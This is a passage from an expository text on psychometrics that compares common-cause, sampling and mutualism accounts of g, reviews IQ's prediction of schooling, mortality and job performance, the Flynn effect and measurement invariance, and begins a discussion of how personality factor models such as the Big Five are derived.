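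Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, and the equation then reduces to:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With three abilities and couplings of 0.2, the first ability ends up at K₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃. Solving the three equations together gives:

x₁ = (5/18)(4K₁ + K₂ + K₃)

The other two abilities follow the same pattern, each with a weight of 4 on its own limit and 1 on the other two. Each adult ability therefore depends on all three limits, even though the limits are uncorrelated. If the limits have equal variances, the covariance of the first two abilities is proportional to 4×1 + 1×4 + 1×1 = 9, and the variance of each is proportional to 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, so their correlation is 9/18 = 0.5.

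This agreement is no accident of the numbers. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that mutualism with equal couplings and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same table of covariances. More people or more accurate tests would therefore not help a researcher who had only that table. The accounts differ in what should happen when something in a person changes:

| Account | What improves | Which scores rise |
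|---|---|---|
| Common cause | g, by one standard deviation | All three, by 0.707 of a standard deviation |
| Sampling | One elementary process | Only the tests that draw on that process |
| Mutualism | The growth limit of one ability, by 9 points | That ability by 10 points and the other two by 2.5 each, once growth is complete |

Whether researchers treat g as a cause of test scores or as an index of them can also affect what they conclude from the same data. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, examined 278 American students who had taken two tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. The students' college admission scores in maths, English and reading stood in for g. An earlier study had used a reflective model, which treats g as a cause of the scores, and concluded that differences in this kind of understanding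 were "not much more than g". Navarro and colleagues reproduced that model, which fitted well, and then treated g as an index. In the second analysis, the link between g and understanding others seemed to run largely through the two language tests. The first analysis suggests that a general ability helps people understand others, and the second suggests that language does. However, admission tests in three subjects are a narrow basis for measuring g.

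### Factor scores that the tests leave open

Even if Spearman was right that one factor underlies the scores, the three tests don't fully determine how much of it each person has. Statisticians call this factor indeterminacy. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a person's scores in standard deviations from the mean. The best prediction of g from the tests is 0.354(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). This prediction has a variance of 0.75, but g has a variance of 1 by definition, so a remainder, u, has to supply the other 0.25. The model requires only that u has that variance and is uncorrelated with every test. If u meets the requirement, so does −u, and there are at least two sets of factor scores:

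g₁ = 0.354(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + u

g₂ = 0.354(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − u

g₁ and g₂ each correlate at 0.707 with every test and reproduce the correlations of 0.5 between tests, so no fit statistic can distinguish them. Yet they correlate with each other at only 0.5 (0.75 − 0.25).

Weber and colleagues gave psychology students and psychologists a case with the same three tests, which correlate at 0.5. A client scores one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, and the assessor has to give a single IQ. Of the 75 respondents who knew the IQ scale, 58 averaged the scores and answered 130. The correct IQ for the combined score is 137, because averaging two standard deviations above the mean on three tests is rarer than scoring that high on one. The best prediction of the client's g, however, is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 132. If the client's u is half a standard deviation,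 a typical size, the client's g is 139 in the first set of factor scores and 124 in the second.

Longer batteries reduce the problem. With 19 tests that each load 0.707 on the same factor, even the two most different sets of factor scores correlate at 0.9. A psychologist who uses a long battery can be fairly confident of how people rank on g. A long battery doesn't help to decide whether g is a cause or an index, because Thomson's bonds would produce an equally well-determined factor.

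### The same factor from different batteries

Spearman predicted that the choice of tests would hardly matter as long as they were varied enough, and called this the indifference of the indicator. The prediction was risky because the people who design intelligence batteries disagree about what intelligence is and choose different tasks. Each battery could easily have had its own general factor, and Lippmann's complaint that testers merely guess which abilities matter would then have been hard to answer.

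Johnson and four colleagues tested the prediction in 2004 by extracting g from three batteries that the same people had taken. According to Procopio and colleagues, the correlations between the factors were 0.99. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the test with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The men's range of ability was also somewhat narrower than usual. All the correlations between the g factors were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test has four very similar pattern-completion tasks, so its general factor probably includes whatever is specific to such puzzles.

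This is an impressive convergence of scores. These batteries differ in their contents and still yield the same factor, whereas Regnault's air thermometers agreed with one another but not with thermometers filled with another gas. The results rule out the possibility that g is an arbitrary product of one publisher's choice of tasks. They also make it hard to maintain that the mind has several abilities with nothing connecting them.

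But sampling and mutualism can also account for the agreement. Suppose six tests all correlate at 0.5 and are divided into two batteries of three. The two batteries' total scores correlate at 0.75. Each total would correlate equally with the total of any three other tests of the same kind, so its reliability is also 0.75. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.75/0.75, a perfect correlation between the two general factors. The calculation uses only the 0.5 correlations, so the result is the same whether they come from a common cause, from tests that each sample a random half of Thomson's bonds, or from six abilities with equal couplings of about 0.12. *Still just 1 g* presents the 2004 result as evidence of a unitary general intelligence. The result is good evidence that the batteries share one general factor, but not that the factor corresponds to a single thing in the people who took them.

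### A general factor in the genes

Genetic data might seem a better way to distinguish a cause from an index. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare many people's DNA at very many places and record which variants go with slightly higher scores. Two tests have a high genetic correlation if the same variants go with higher scores on both. Procopio and colleagues combined such results for seven mostly nonverbal tests, taken by British adults in the UK Biobank, and five reading and language tests, taken by children and young adults in 22 other groups. Sample sizes ranged from about 11,000 to more than 330,000 people per test.

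The genetic correlations among the twelve tests averaged 0.45. A single factor, which the researchers call genomic g, accounted for an average of 46.8 percent of the genetic variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning, and its genetic correlation with the results of a separate large study of intelligence was about 1. The genetic overlap between the adults' tests and the children's tests averaged 0.32. Because the adults and children were different people, tiredness or effort on a particular day can't explain this overlap. Along with the results from different batteries, it is the best evidence that the positive manifold reflects something lasting about people.

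These figures overstate the study's support for a single cause. The tests form clusters, with genetic correlations averaging 0.84 among the language tests and 0.59 among the Biobank tests, and the one-factor model fitted poorly. If one genetic factor explained all the overlap, removing it should have left correlations close to zero. The average fell to −0.07, as expected after removing what the tests share, but individual pairs ranged from −0.72 to 0.66. Procopio and colleagues used one factor to see what remained without it, and say that a hierarchical model would fit better. They also note that all the participants were of European ancestry, that the Biobank tests are short and not very reliable, and that differences in age and tests between the two sources may have contributed to the poor fit.

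Mutualism would also produce a genomic g. Suppose that separate sets of genes influence the three growth limits in the earlier example. A variant that raises the limit for vocabulary will also be associated with slightly better reasoning and memory, because a larger vocabulary helps those abilities grow. If the genetic contributions to the limits vary equally, the genetic correlations between the adult abilities will be 0.5, and a general factor will account for half of the genetic variance. That is close to what Procopio and colleagues found, although no gene in the example acts on more than one limit. Under sampling, too, a variant that affects one process will be associated with every test that uses that process. Researchers would have to find out what the variants do during development to tell these accounts apart.

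### Objections, replies and a direct test

Critics of sampling, including Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, pointed to results that seem odd if correlations come from shared processes. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are clearly related but often correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of many scattered bonds should impair every ability a little. Van der Maas and colleagues question how robust these findings are. Process overlap theory can also explain the effects of brain damage, because damage to a process that handles only words or only shapes should have specific effects.

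Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* by reanalysing data on 228 young adults. The participants had taken 18 subtests of reasoning, speed and memory, along with computer tasks that measured selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions. If g comes from several overlapping processes, each kind of attention should explain a different part of it and different correlations among the subtests. Instead, the two kinds of attention and decision speed all explained the same part, as one would expect if they shared a common basis with g.

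The result is only weak evidence against the theory, because Troche and colleagues measured just two aspects of attention and allow that other processes might show the predicted pattern. Kovacs and Conway had deliberately not specified which executive processes underlie g, because they considered research on attention too divided to justify a choice. Defenders of the theory can therefore attribute almost any failed prediction to testing the wrong processes. Conway and colleagues also found a discrepancy when they compared their own simulation with three existing datasets, and they attributed it largely to problems with the methods of earlier studies.

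Gilles Gignac raised the main objections to mutualism. He argued that g is stable from about the age of three, whereas if abilities became correlated through mutual influence, the correlations should be weaker in small children. He also thought it very unlikely that mutual influences would produce what looks like a single factor, and he didn't find the leftover correlations he expected in several datasets. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was incorrect. The three-test example supports them on the single-factor objection, because equal couplings leave no correlations once the factor is removed. Gignac can still ask why the couplings between abilities as different as memory and drawing should be even roughly equal.

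Another difficulty is that practice at one skill often does little for others. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that the couplings can be weak and scattered, and a few can be negative. With fifteen abilities instead of three, equal couplings of only about 0.05 produce correlations of 0.5. They also found that a mutualism network fitted data from a widely used adult intelligence battery better than a hierarchy with g at the top. But they had dropped the couplings that weren't statistically significant in those data, which gave the network an advantage. A better fit also doesn't show that any ability helped another to grow. Following children over time, or improving one ability early and measuring the others later, would be a stricter test.

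Van der Maas and colleagues consider the main weakness of the common-cause account to be that, after a century, researchers still do not agree on where g comes from or how it operates in the brain. They suspect that several explanations are partly right, and have built one model that combines mutualism, sampling, a few especially influential abilities such as working memory, and feedback from the environment. The combination is plausible, but a model with so many parts is harder to refute than any one of them.

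### What experts mean by intelligence

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading investigators what they thought intelligence was, and published fourteen replies. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as the ability to respond well, judged by truth or fact. He noted that the best of a thousand children at mental multiplication would not also be the best at verbal puzzles, and wrote that assuming a test had measured some general power behind every intellectual task would "fly directly in the face of all that is known". He recommended that testers claim only that the scores predict performance on other intellectual tasks, which they could show. Terman, in the same symposium, equated intelligence with abstract thinking and held that the important differences would not be found in the senses or perception. Later researchers looked for them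 there, using inspection time.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings was prominent in both sets of answers. The main addition was metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking. The later definitions were more sophisticated, but Urbina and Dillon think the experts may also have disagreed more. Sternberg and Detterman needed fifty-five categories and combinations of categories to classify the twenty-four definitions. The experts had not adopted Boring's proposal to let the tests define intelligence.

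*Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports that one definition of intelligence has had widespread though not unanimous support among experts since the mid-1990s. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. *Intelligence and Moral Development* nevertheless concludes that there is apparently no consensus definition in the literature. The two assessments are easier to reconcile because the popular definition lists what intelligent people can do and treats those abilities as belonging together, as the positive manifold suggests, but doesn't explain why they do. Spearman and Thomson, who explained the correlations differently, could both have accepted most of it.

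## Intelligence scores that predict well and are still hard to interpret

Schools and employers have used intelligence tests for a century, even though psychologists have not agreed on what explains the positive manifold. On the pragmatic view, this is justified because a score is useful if it predicts something people care about, whatever it measures. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) argues against using such predictions as evidence of what the tests measure. It quotes a review for the American Psychological Association that credits intelligence measurement with "utilitarian value" because IQ predicts school grades, work performance and other kinds of success reasonably well.

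### School and survival

IQ correlates with school achievement at about 0.5. Richardson and Norgate object that the two measures are not independent, because test designers since Binet have considered what schools teach and demand when choosing items. This objection is serious if someone offers the correlation as proof that the test measures intelligence, but it matters much less to a school that only wants to know which pupils are likely to need help.

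Intelligence scores also predict health, which is harder to explain by overlap between what the test and the outcome measure. On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave a 45-minute test of verbal and non-verbal reasoning to about 94 percent of the schoolchildren born in 1936. Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, matched 65,765 of them to records that ran to the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died. Each additional 15 points or so was associated with a 28 percent lower rate of death from respiratory disease, a 25 percent lower rate from coronary heart disease and a 24 percent lower rate from stroke. For cancers unrelated to smoking, the difference was only 4 percent and may have been due to chance. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, found a 20 percent lower risk of death from all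 causes in the same cohort, and the risk fell as scores rose across the full range.

Poverty could cause both low scores and early deaths. In a representative subsample, Calvin and colleagues adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home, absence from school and other background factors, and the associations shrank by only 10 to 26 percent. In a second Scottish cohort, adjusting for smoking and adult social position reduced the associations by 16 to 58 percent, so part of the link probably comes from how people lived and worked as adults. High scorers may also manage their illnesses better, or the test may partly reflect how well the whole body functions.

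*Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that a much simpler measurement than an IQ test predicts deaths about as well. Someone who only wants to predict deaths can use whichever measure is cheaper. But the fact that IQ scores predict deaths doesn't show that intelligence is what matters.

### How 0.51 became 0.31

The best-known estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance is 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported in 1998. The average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues examined those corrections in 2022 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

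The first correction deals with errors in supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of job performance. Hunter assumed that these ratings have a reliability of 0.60. Random error lowers a correlation, and the standard remedy is to divide by the square root of the reliability:

0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The second correction deals with range restriction. Suppose an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on a test. Their scores will spread only about 0.6 times as widely as those of all applicants, so the test will predict performance less well among them than it would have among everyone who applied. Hunter's correction for this raised the correlation by 42 percent, from 0.36 to 0.51.

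Sackett and colleagues accepted the formula but objected to using it on these studies. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and none of the employers had used the scores to hire. The range of scores would be restricted only if employers had hired on some other basis that correlated with the test. Even if that correlation were 0.5 and employers took one applicant in five, the scores would keep at least 90 percent of their original spread. A correction as large as Hunter's would require a correlation of at least 0.8, but the highest correlations they could find between different kinds of selection method were around 0.5. They therefore dropped the second correction.

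That brings the estimate back to 0.36. The rest of the fall came from the choice of data. Schmidt and Hunter had used jobs of medium complexity. Sackett and colleagues included all jobs, added newer American studies and two European meta-analyses, and got an average of 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction.

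One way to compare these estimates is to pick two workers at random and ask how often the one with the higher test score is also the better performer. If both scores and performance follow the normal curve, the answers are:

| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variation | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% of pairs |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% of pairs |
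| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 5% | 57% of pairs |

Guessing would be right in half of the pairs. The revision is embarrassing for anyone who relied on the old figure, but it also supports the pragmatic position, because Sackett and colleagues found and corrected a decades-old error without having to decide what g is.

Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend correcting for range restriction in studies of current employees. *It takes more than meta analysis to kill cognitive ability* makes the same argument against Sackett and colleagues, and adds that they should have controlled for job complexity. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite research on clerical work in which the observed correlation was 0.23 for applicants and 0.21 for current employees. If range restriction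 were severe only in the applicant studies, we would expect their correlations to be clearly lower. The similar correlations suggest that restriction was similar in both designs, though they don't show how much there was.

Cucina and Hayes also question whether supervisors' ratings are the right thing to predict. In one set of studies by Hunter, ability correlated at 0.27 with ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers are scored as they carry out tasks from the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, had already cautioned that people tend to perform at their best when observed for a short time, which can differ from how they perform over a year. Cucina and Hayes doubt that this is generally true of hands-on tests, because researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research,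 which may reduce their effort. Richardson and Norgate cite a study of salespeople that found the reverse pattern for sales figures, with ability correlating at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and at only 0.04 with sales. A pragmatist who uses the scores without defining intelligence still has to define good work, since the estimates range from almost nothing to about 0.5 depending on that definition.

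The new estimates also change what an employer should do. Sackett and colleagues modelled a hiring process that combined a cognitive test with five other methods, including structured interviews and integrity tests. Giving the cognitive test no weight lowered the correlation between the combined score and job performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. Cognitive tests also show the largest average difference between White and Black test-takers of the methods compared (0.79 of a standard deviation), so an employer who wants a diverse workforce could now reasonably leave the test out. But the tests are quick to use, suit applicants without experience, and remain the best available predictor of how well people learn in long training programmes, although Sackett and colleagues note that nobody has rechecked the training figures for the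 same error. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) continued the argument.

### Rising scores

All these correlations compare people who took a test at about the same time. Comparing generations is harder. Publishers periodically give a revised intelligence test to a new representative sample and reset the average to 100, which is called re-norming. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, used re-norming results to measure how performance had changed over time. Suppose a group of people in 1980 average 100 on a test normed that year and 109 on a test normed in 1950. The average person in 1980 then performs as well as someone who was nine points above average in 1950.

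This rise in scores is called the Flynn effect. Researchers also find it when they give successive generations the same test. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports average gains per decade of about three points for full IQ, three to four for reasoning about new problems and two for acquired knowledge. Gains seem to have slowed since the 1980s, and studies have found stagnation or decline in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' scores for reasoning with figures fell by about five points in a decade.

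A gain of three points per decade adds up to thirty in a century, so by today's norms the average adult of a hundred years ago would have an IQ of about 70, and half of that generation would score even lower. Because 70 is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, few people would believe that these scores mean the same thing for their great-grandparents as they do today.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Flynn effect matters wherever an IQ cutoff decides something, such as a diagnosis of intellectual disability or, in the United States, whether a convicted person may be executed. At the average rate of change, someone who scores 73 on a test with twenty-year-old norms would score about 67 for the same performance on a newly normed one, which is below a cutoff of 70.

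Giangrande and colleagues looked for IQ gains across both birth dates and test versions in 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between the ages of 7 and 15 with three successive versions of a children's intelligence test from 1957 to 1999. Later-born children scored higher on the same version, and scores fell when a new version came in. Non-verbal IQ rose more than verbal IQ in the comparison between versions, but verbal IQ rose slightly more in the comparison between birth dates. The gains on the subtests also didn't closely follow the subtests' loadings on g. Some researchers call gains of this sort "hollow", meaning that people have become better at particular tasks but not more intelligent. Others reply that a better environment lets people specialise, so uneven gains are to be expected.

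### Whether the same score means the same ability

Researchers can test part of this dispute by checking for measurement invariance. A measure has this property if people with the same level of the attribute get the same expected scores, whatever group or generation they belong to. In the one-factor model, a person's expected score on a subtest is:

expected score = τ + λF

F is the ability, λ is the subtest's loading on it, and τ is the expected score of someone with F = 0, which can be set at the average of the first group. Invariance requires τ and λ to be the same in both groups. Suppose that researchers gave four subtests to one group of adults in 1970 and another in 2000, and that the ability rose by half a standard deviation in between. Each subtest should then have risen by half its loading. The last column shows a result that breaks the rule:

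| Subtest | Loading | Gain under invariance | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Finding similarities | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Two people of the same ability, one from each group, would have the same expected scores on the first three subtests, but the person from 2000 would be expected to score 0.60 higher on finding similarities. Perhaps schools had begun to teach children to sort things into categories. This 0.60 difference, rather than a difference in ability, would account for nearly a third of the average gain across the four subtests.

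The conclusion assumes that the first three subtests were equally difficult for both generations. The same gains would result if the ability had risen by 1.7 standard deviations and those three subtests had become harder for the later generation. Researchers prefer the original explanation because it treats only one subtest as an exception, rather than three. They also have to assume a reflective model, in which an underlying attribute causes the scores, because testing for invariance means holding that attribute constant. If g is only an index of the scores, there is no such attribute.

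In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues tested invariance between generations in five data sets. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. For the other two, they reanalyzed results published by other researchers. They concluded that invariance across generations was "untenable". Some subtests, though not all, had the kind of bias in the example, which adds the same amount at every level of ability.

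This means that researchers can't read the whole gain as an increase in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure, but the gains weren't necessarily imaginary, and the tests may still rank people well within a generation. Invariance did hold for the German figural test, so the decline in its scores is better evidence of a change in ability than a decline on a test that wasn't checked for invariance. That result still doesn't establish which ability the test measures.

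Other researchers have looked for a change in the positive manifold, the positive correlations among different cognitive tests. If people in later generations specialise more, their skill at one kind of task should predict their skill at another less well. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among subtests weakened.

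Oberleiter and colleagues found no such weakening in an unusual group of 204 people whom the Austrian Armed Forces had accepted as pilots or air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016. The recruits had taken up to twelve subtests, depending on the year. From 1992 to 2007 the average score rose on all twelve, though several of the gains could have been due to chance. Only three subtests were used through 2016. Over that period, verbal fluency rose by about three points per decade, memory for digits rose by a little less than two, and verbal analogies fell by about three. The share of variation explained by a single factor showed no systematic trend.

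The size of a change on any one subtest is uncertain because there were so few recruits, and Oberleiter and colleagues advise against taking the largest gains at face value. The forces had also accepted only people with above-average overall ability, which would make it harder to detect a weakening of the correlations. Oberleiter and colleagues couldn't check for invariance because they had no answers to individual items.

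Even a stable positive manifold would not show that g had risen. If every recruit in 2016 scored ten points higher in arithmetic because of better teaching, every correlation with arithmetic would stay the same. Giangrande and colleagues also note that the strength of the correlations depends on several features of the measurement model, so it doesn't directly indicate a change in the average level of g.

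### Raising a score on purpose

Experiments and changes in schooling offer better evidence than comparisons between generations, because researchers know more about what changed. The simplest way to raise a score is to take the test again. In *Retesting in Selection* (2007), Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues combined 50 studies and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points. The gain was larger when people also received coaching or took the same form of the test.

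If g had risen, the subtests with the highest g loadings should have gained the most, as in the third column of the table above. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) reports the opposite in 64 studies of retesting. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a subtest's loading and its gain was −1. The correlation is that strong partly because of the corrections, but its direction fits the ordinary view that people who retake a test have learned how to do that test.

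Schooling has more lasting effects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people. Because brighter children tend to stay in school longer, they used only studies that could separate the effect of schooling on intelligence from the effect of intelligence on schooling, for example by comparing people before and after a country raised its school-leaving age. An extra year of education added between one and five IQ points, depending on the type of study.

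Those points may not represent a rise in general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, studied 1,091 people who had taken the Scottish test in 1947 and took further tests at about age 70. A model in which education improved specific skills directly, without raising g, fitted the data best. If intelligence is g, this result suggests that education did not raise intelligence. But getting better at arithmetic is a real gain in ability, and on the formative reading a rise in several of the component skills is a rise in the index.

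Brain-training programmes have a weaker record. In *Putting brain training to the test*, Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise tasks online several times a week for six weeks. Participants improved on those tasks, but the gains did not transfer to other tasks, even closely related ones. Earlier experiments had suggested that training working memory could raise reasoning scores. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on such training and found no convincing evidence that it raised these scores when the comparison group was also given an activity. A higher score on a practised task is therefore poor evidence that a broader ability has improved, and researchers need to test people on tasks they haven't practised.

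### When prediction is enough

A college that has compared ten years of entrance scores with first-year marks can use the scores for next year's applicants without any theory of g. It can do so because the applicants come from much the same schools and the college uses the scores for the same purpose as before. In such a case, the pragmatist is right that asking what the scores measure would add little to the decision.

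The case is weaker when a test is used with a new population. In *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Holden and Tanenbaum (2023) describe an analysis of an American children's battery that found 23 items biased against Black children and 13 biased against White children. The biases roughly cancelled out in the average scores, so comparing averages would not have revealed them. A later edition of the battery passed a test of invariance for White, Black and Hispanic students. Correlating scores with an outcome cannot replace this kind of check, because the outcome may have the same bias. Richardson and Norgate cite evidence that unconscious ethnic bias affects supervisors' ratings. If a test disadvantages the same workers, it will predict the ratings well because of the shared bias.

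The Scottish children who scored 15 points higher lived longer, but raising a child's score by 15 points wouldn't necessarily lengthen the child's life. Drilling children on the items of the 1947 test would presumably have raised their scores without improving their health. An extra year of school might have improved both. The correlation can't distinguish these cases because it comes from children whose scores nobody had tried to change.

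A score also becomes harder to interpret when people treat it as a target. Once applicants know that a test decides who gets a job, some pay for coaching, and a high score can reflect the coaching as well as whatever used to make the test predictive. The problem is more extreme with AI models trained on test content.

A pragmatist can respond to these problems by testing the predictions again. Without defining intelligence, researchers can check whether the test predicts grades in the new population, follow the children who received the extra schooling, and compare coached applicants with uncoached ones after a year in the job. This works well when the outcome arrives soon and people agree on how to measure it, as with first-year marks. It works less well for survival, which took 68 years to observe in Scotland, or for job performance, which experts still disagree about how to measure. Nobody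 can repeat the studies after every change in schools or jobs, so the pragmatist needs some idea of what the scores depend on to judge which changes matter.

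## Personality: how many traits there are and what a trait is

Personality traits are lasting patterns in how people feel, think and behave. Psychologists have proposed anywhere from one basic trait to several dozen. Intelligence researchers agree on the main pattern they have to explain, which is that cognitive tests of all kinds correlate positively. Personality researchers have no such starting point, and there is no obvious limit to what they could ask about traits.

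### From the dictionary to the Big Five

Many of these proposals began with words from a dictionary. According to the lexical hypothesis, people coin words, such as "talkative" or "rude", for the differences between people that matter to them, so a researcher can find the main traits by studying the words. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) describe the usual procedure. Researchers choose a manageable set of words, ask people to rate themselves or someone they know on each one, and use factor analysis to reduce the correlations between the ratings to a few dimensions.

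In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled a list of 17,953 English words for describing people. That was too many for people to rate themselves on, so later researchers had to shorten the list. Raymond Cattell sorted the words by meaning, reduced them to a few dozen variables, and settled on sixteen factors. Other psychologists who analysed ratings on Cattell's variables found fewer. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five in 1961, as did Warren Norman in 1963.

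These became the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, sad or angry) and openness to new ideas and experiences. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae arrived at a similar set through questionnaires and called it the Five-Factor Model. According to *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, the two versions differ somewhat in method and interpretation of the factors, but are more alike than different.

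The main rivals cover much of the same ground:

| Proposal | Broad traits | Relation to the Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| General factor of personality | 1 | Combines the socially desirable ends of all five |
| Stability and plasticity | 2 | Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism; plasticity combines extraversion and openness |
| Hans Eysenck's model | 3 | Keeps extraversion and neuroticism, and adds psychoticism, which covers coldness and impulsiveness |
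| HEXACO | 6 | Adds honesty-humility and redraws agreeableness and neuroticism |
| Cattell's model | 16 | Divides personality into narrower traits that correlate with one another |

Eysenck considered agreeableness and conscientiousness parts of psychoticism, whereas his opponents considered psychoticism a mixture of low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, 2026) points out that each side argued that the other's model reduced to its own, which could count against both. It also reports that the general factor correlates at 0.86 with questionnaires on emotional intelligence, and that some researchers suspect the two are the same.

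Researchers also divide the Big Five into narrower traits called facets, usually 24 to 30 in all, but many facets don't fit under just one of the five. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (Bouguettaya and Stuart, 2025) cites an analysis of 268 facet scales from 13 questionnaires, in which more than half belonged to several of the Big Five at once. The most common combinations involved agreeableness.

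### Two sets of factors for the same answers

The models differ partly because factor analysis doesn't produce a unique set of factors. With one factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. With two uncorrelated factors, it is the sum of two such products:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂

Suppose people rate themselves on four adjectives. One psychologist explains the correlations by dominance and warmth, and another by extraversion and agreeableness:

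| Adjective | Dominance | Warmth | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.707 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Affectionate | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sociable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Yielding | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.707 |

In the first psychologist's solution, "assertive" and "sociable" correlate at 0.707 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the second, they correlate at 0.5 × 0.707 + (−0.5) × 0 = 0.35. The two solutions also agree on the other five pairs, so they fit any data on these four adjectives equally well.

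Statisticians call the change from one solution to the other a rotation. If the adjectives are points on a map and the factors are its two axes, this rotation turns the axes by 45 degrees and leaves the points where they are. Any other angle would reproduce the correlations equally well. A person who is one standard deviation above average in both dominance and warmth is 1.4 standard deviations above average in extraversion and average in agreeableness, so whether this person is unusual in one way or two depends on the rotation.

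Researchers usually choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to interpret. The most common rule, varimax, favors factors on which each item loads either strongly or hardly at all. It doesn't favor either solution in this example, because in each one, two adjectives load on a single factor and two load on both. The choice between these axes also comes up in practice. Many psychologists who study how people treat one another use dominance and warmth, and a similar rotation accounts for part of the difference between HEXACO and the Big Five. In HEXACO, a quick temper counts as low agreeableness, whereas in Big Five questionnaires it usually counts as neuroticism.

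The effect also appears in real data. Cutler and Condon reanalysed a well-known set of 899 ratings on 435 adjectives that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg published in 1996. Five factors accounted for 22.4 percent of the variation in the ratings. Before rotation, the first factor made up 32 percent of that variation and the fifth 10 percent. After a varimax rotation, the shares were 27 and 12 percent, so the smaller factors looked somewhat more important, and only extraversion stayed nearly the same.

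### How many factors to keep

A factor analysis can produce as many factors as there are items, so the researcher has to decide how many to keep. The usual rules rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each factor accounts for. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variation as three items contain. One rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. In the scree test, researchers plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep the factors that come before the line flattens out.

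The eigenvalue rule and the scree test can give very different numbers of factors. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) used a 43-item questionnaire with 632 Tsimane, members of an indigenous people in Bolivia. The eigenvalue rule gave eleven factors and the scree test gave one. When a separate sample rated their spouses, the eigenvalue rule again gave eleven and the scree test gave two.

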